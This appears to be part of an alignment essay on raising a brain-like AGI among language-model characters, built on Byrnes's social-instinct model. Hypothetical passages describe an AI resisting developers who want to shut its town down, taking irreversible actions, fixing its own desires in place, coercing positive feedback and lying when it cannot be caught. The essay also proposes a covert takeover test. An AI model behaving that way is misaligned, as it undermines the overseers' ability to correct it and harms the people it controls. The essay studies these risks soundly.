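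*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a solution that starts with crude innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, human voices and touch. When one fires, it raises a flag that roughly means "thinking of a person". A learning circuit called a short-term predictor then learns which concepts tend to be active when the flag goes up, and can later raise the flag by itself, even when nobody is there. A fear of spiders spreads in the same way, from seeing a spider to hearing that one is behind you.

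The circuits also need a signal of what the other person feels. Watching a man get punched in the stomach activates some of the same concepts as being punched, and this sends a weak cringe signal to the innate circuits. Byrnes suggests that the flag makes the brain briefly ignore its own bodily feelings, so the circuits can treat any feeling that arrives then as the other person's. If that person is a friend, Sympathy Reward then responds to the feeling. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the predictor, but less so about the later steps.

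Concordia's characters consist of sentences, so they would not set off any of these detectors. A learner might hear from Ruth all day and still regard her as an object that supplies useful things rather than as a social partner.

The developers could give her a face and a voice. The detectors don't have to be very selective, since a newly hatched gosling will accept a boot or a box as its mother. Byrnes expects ordinary machine learning to be good enough to detect human faces and speech. Text alone can sometimes be enough to evoke a person's sympathy. Byrnes cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA, as a real case of misplaced sympathy.

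However, Lemoine had lived among people all his life before he talked to LaMDA. In Byrnes's scheme, the predictor first learns from occasions when a detector fires, and only then extends the reaction to words. A learner trained only on text would have no reaction to extend. It would be safer to start with video of real people and introduce the characters later.

Byrnes's tentative plan is close to this. The AGI would watch a lot of video, and programmers would then find and label its internal concepts of human emotions so that the drives could use them. He would like a detailed model of human emotions to guide the labelling, but there isn't one. The AGI would also talk with live humans, so that Approval Reward has something to respond to. Characters could replace the humans in some of those conversations. But they would be a bad basis for the labelling, because the concept that programmers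 labelled "pleased" might actually mean "writes effusive thanks".

### Whether their reactions teach the right lesson

Social instincts might seem to protect the learner from characters that react wrongly. Byrnes thinks people assume by default that others feel what they would feel in the same situation. A learner that hates losing things would expect Ruth to be upset about a theft, even if she smiled.

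The learner's instincts give it a better first guess than a chatbot has about whether a baker minds being robbed. But people drop an assumption like this when they notice that it keeps making wrong predictions. If the learner robs fifty bakers and they all keep smiling, it will conclude that bakers don't mind. The findings about agreeable characters therefore seem to apply to this learner fairly directly.

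*Virtually Impossible*, by Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, raises the deeper objection that researchers can't yet learn about real people by studying virtual ones, because they would first have to show that the two correspond in five ways. The last column of the table applies these five requirements to Ruth.

| What has to correspond | Why it matters | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism that decides what to do next | Different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour | A language model predicts what she would do |
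| Surroundings and bodily experience | People also perceive through touch, smell and pain | She has never burned her hand on an oven |
| Evolutionary and personal history | Inherited drives and a lifetime of events shape reactions | She has a written backstory |
| Society and culture | People from different cultures handle stress differently | Her culture comes from her persona and the model's training text |
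| Institutions | Courts, schools and markets shape decisions | She has only the ones the developers built |

A pocket watch illustrates the problem. A programmer who watched its hands for a few hours could write a digital copy that seems perfect, but the copy wouldn't tick, lose accuracy through friction, stop in water or run down after several days. Even results from animals, which share much of our evolution, often don't hold for people. Fewer than 8% of promising cancer treatments developed in animals have led to successful treatments for people.

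Kugele and colleagues wanted simulations that explain how behavior is produced. This is a stricter requirement than companionship, because a learner mostly needs a partner that behaves realistically. Their paper is also dated in places, since it describes social simulations as models of whole populations rather than individuals, and newer simulated towns like Smallville do model individuals.

A learning agent does more than observe language-model characters. It will also mistreat or neglect them, and they may not react as a real person would. Ruth, the baker, may stay cordial through treatment that would make a real baker go to the police, especially if the simulated town has no police.

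Developers could test the characters for each of the five correspondences. For example, experiments have found that people are less likely to help somebody in trouble when many others are present. Developers could stage an accident in front of two characters and then in front of twenty. If the characters help equally often, the learner won't find out that a crowd may fail to help an injured person.

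### Whether concern for characters extends to people

An agent can come to prefer the company it grew up with even if nobody designed it to. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) recreated an earlier study in which real zebrafish preferred fish of the colour they had grown up with, whatever their own colour.

The simulated version had four orange fish and four blue ones, and each group grew up in its own white virtual cup. The fish saw through a low-resolution camera and trained by reinforcement learning for a million time steps. They were rewarded only for curiosity, not for staying together. A network predicted what each fish would see next, and the reward was larger when the prediction was further off.

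McGraw and colleagues then switched off learning and put each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. The fish spent an average of 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, compared with 50% expected by chance. Five spent over 90% of their time there, and the other three spent 55–63%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since the average would be only about 85% even if the five had spent all their time there. When all eight shared a tank, they separated by colour.

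Curiosity drew each fish toward its companions because other fish were the least predictable things in an empty cup. Swimming near others is very different from caring about them, and these were eight very simple agents. But the learner would also be curious, and its first companions would be characters, so real people would be unfamiliar to it, as fish of the other colour were to these fish. The experiment did not raise any fish in a cup with both colours, so it did not test an obvious remedy, which is to let the learner meet some real people from the start.

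Adults with ordinary social instincts can also come to prefer agreeable company. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one three-week study, people who talked with a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-life interactions. When offered different response styles, most participants chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood.

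Approval Reward would push a learner the same way. Byrnes uses it to explain why powerful people surround themselves with flunkies. If the learner can choose between Ruth, who is always delighted to see it, and a human baker who complains about the noise, it will tend to visit Ruth.

The learner might also care about characters and people separately. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes argues that a brain can attach entirely different feelings to two somewhat similar situations, just as a person can have different opinions about tofu and feta. If he is right, resemblance alone won't extend the learner's concern for Ruth to a human baker.

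The learner could probably tell the human baker and Ruth apart easily. If it thinks a thousand times faster than a person, the baker seems hardly to move, while Ruth can answer much sooner. Byrnes notes that people can fail to feel sympathy because they are not paying attention or because they regard the other person as an automaton, an enemy, unimportant or perfectly fine. The learner could easily see such a slow human as an automaton. Sympathy for somebody who is suffering is also unpleasant, which gives the learner a reason to look for such excuses.

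Too much concern for characters would cause a different problem. Byrnes worries about an AGI that cares so much about teddy bears that it spends resources on them instead of on people. A learner that grew up with Ruth might put her interests ahead of a stranger's. The developers will presumably want to switch the town off eventually, and a learner that cares about its neighbours would have a reason to stop them.

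The best reply is that the developers decide what the detectors respond to. If they tune the detectors to human faces and voices and let the learner watch real people first, the learner would see Ruth as another person, perhaps a slightly odd one. Its concern would start with people, so it would not have to spread to them from characters. This makes the third premise more plausible, but it also means the characters do less to form the learner's concern.

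### Whether the lessons last

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning all its life. So he suggests, as a rough starting point, that after a long time in the real world its behaviour will depend on its innate drives and that world, not on its childhood. Programmers can choose where it grows up, but not what the real world is like. He compares it to grown children who move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better, whether their parents like it or not.

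This follows from his account of desires, which last only as long as they predict reward. If the town taught the learner that thefts don't matter, it would learn otherwise when shopkeepers got angry. A habit of keeping promises learned in the town would also fade unless the learner's drives and the people around it kept rewarding the habit. Continual learning therefore gives us less reason to hope that a good town will produce a kind AGI, or to worry that a bad town will ruin one.

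The two don't weaken equally, though. Real people also reward flattery, so a learner that picked up the habit from characters has little reason to lose it. A learner that prefers characters to people may avoid the encounters that would correct that preference.

Byrnes himself calls the model oversimplified, mainly because an AGI may take irreversible actions, or fix its own desires in place, before the real world has corrected it. Suppose each encounter with a real person removes 1% of a bad habit. Half of the habit is still there after 69 encounters. This is tolerable if the learner interrupts people, but not if it takes control of things that belong to them, because it may need to do that only once. (The 1% is invented.)

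Developers could try to make the good lessons permanent by freezing the part of the learner that recognises whom to care about. Byrnes's sketch of imprinting in geese works similarly. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector trains a learned circuit to recognise what the gosling's mother looks like, and after that the circuit receives no more corrections. McGraw and colleagues think that their fish needed something like this, because a curious fish that kept learning would go on looking for unpredictable things and would probably not prefer its own group.

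Freezing also has drawbacks. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that the rest of the brain keeps changing, so a frozen circuit might gradually stop matching the concepts it was meant to recognise. Byrnes agreed that this was possible and doubted that it could be solved directly. Freezing would also preserve any mistaken lessons the characters taught. But if learning continues, the AGI's motivations may come to fit its reward function too closely. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) gives the example of an AGI that forces people to give it positive feedback.

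The learner may also have much more power later than it had in the town. Ruth can refuse it a loan or warn the neighbours, but a very capable AGI might have nothing to fear from anybody. Byrnes has wavered on whether kindness would survive such an imbalance of power. He doubts it partly because a mental image of getting caught is often what stops him from lying, and an AGI that could lie without risk would have no such image. But he also dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, and he happily disagrees with people in public although it annoys them. This suggests that he is protecting his pride in being honest more than his reputation. He concludes that some motives can survive even an extreme imbalance, but only if the agent is set up in the right way.

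Characters would allow a test that a human family could not. The developers could let the learner gradually take over the town, starting with the bank and ending with control over what everyone else finds out, and then see whether it still repays Ruth when she can't force it to. As in Cannell's simboxes, the test would be more convincing if the learner didn't know it was in a simulation.

### What researchers have tried

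In 2022, three people from Hamburg's effective altruism community started aintelope, a project to test Byrnes's ideas in simple agents. They built a toy world containing a reinforcement learner and collected more than 60 candidate instincts. They planned to show that a fairly small set of instincts could produce complex behaviour and shorten training, and that a few could produce prosocial behaviour in groups. They hoped the agents would act as though they valued altruism or honesty.

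*aintelope project update* (2024) describes steady but slow progress, mostly by volunteers with full-time jobs. The team worked on a simulated savanna and on agents with several instincts at once, and obtained funding for two members, Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö. The update gives no results on prosocial behaviour.

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) presents a set of safety tests in gridworlds, simple worlds made of squares. The tests have three stages that lead up to cooperation. Homeostasis means keeping a quantity such as hunger within healthy limits, so more food is not always better. The tests could help researchers find out whether an agent with several needs leaves enough for others. But they don't show that instincts make an agent kind, and they include no language-model characters.

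No published experiment seems to have raised an agent with built-in social drives among language-model characters. The simulated fish had companions and the chatbots had simulated people, but neither had social drives. A small experiment could be run before brain-like AGI exists. A simple reinforcement learner with a hand-written aversion to other people's distress could already be placed in a Concordia town, where it would choose its actions from a menu and later meet real people who type their own replies.
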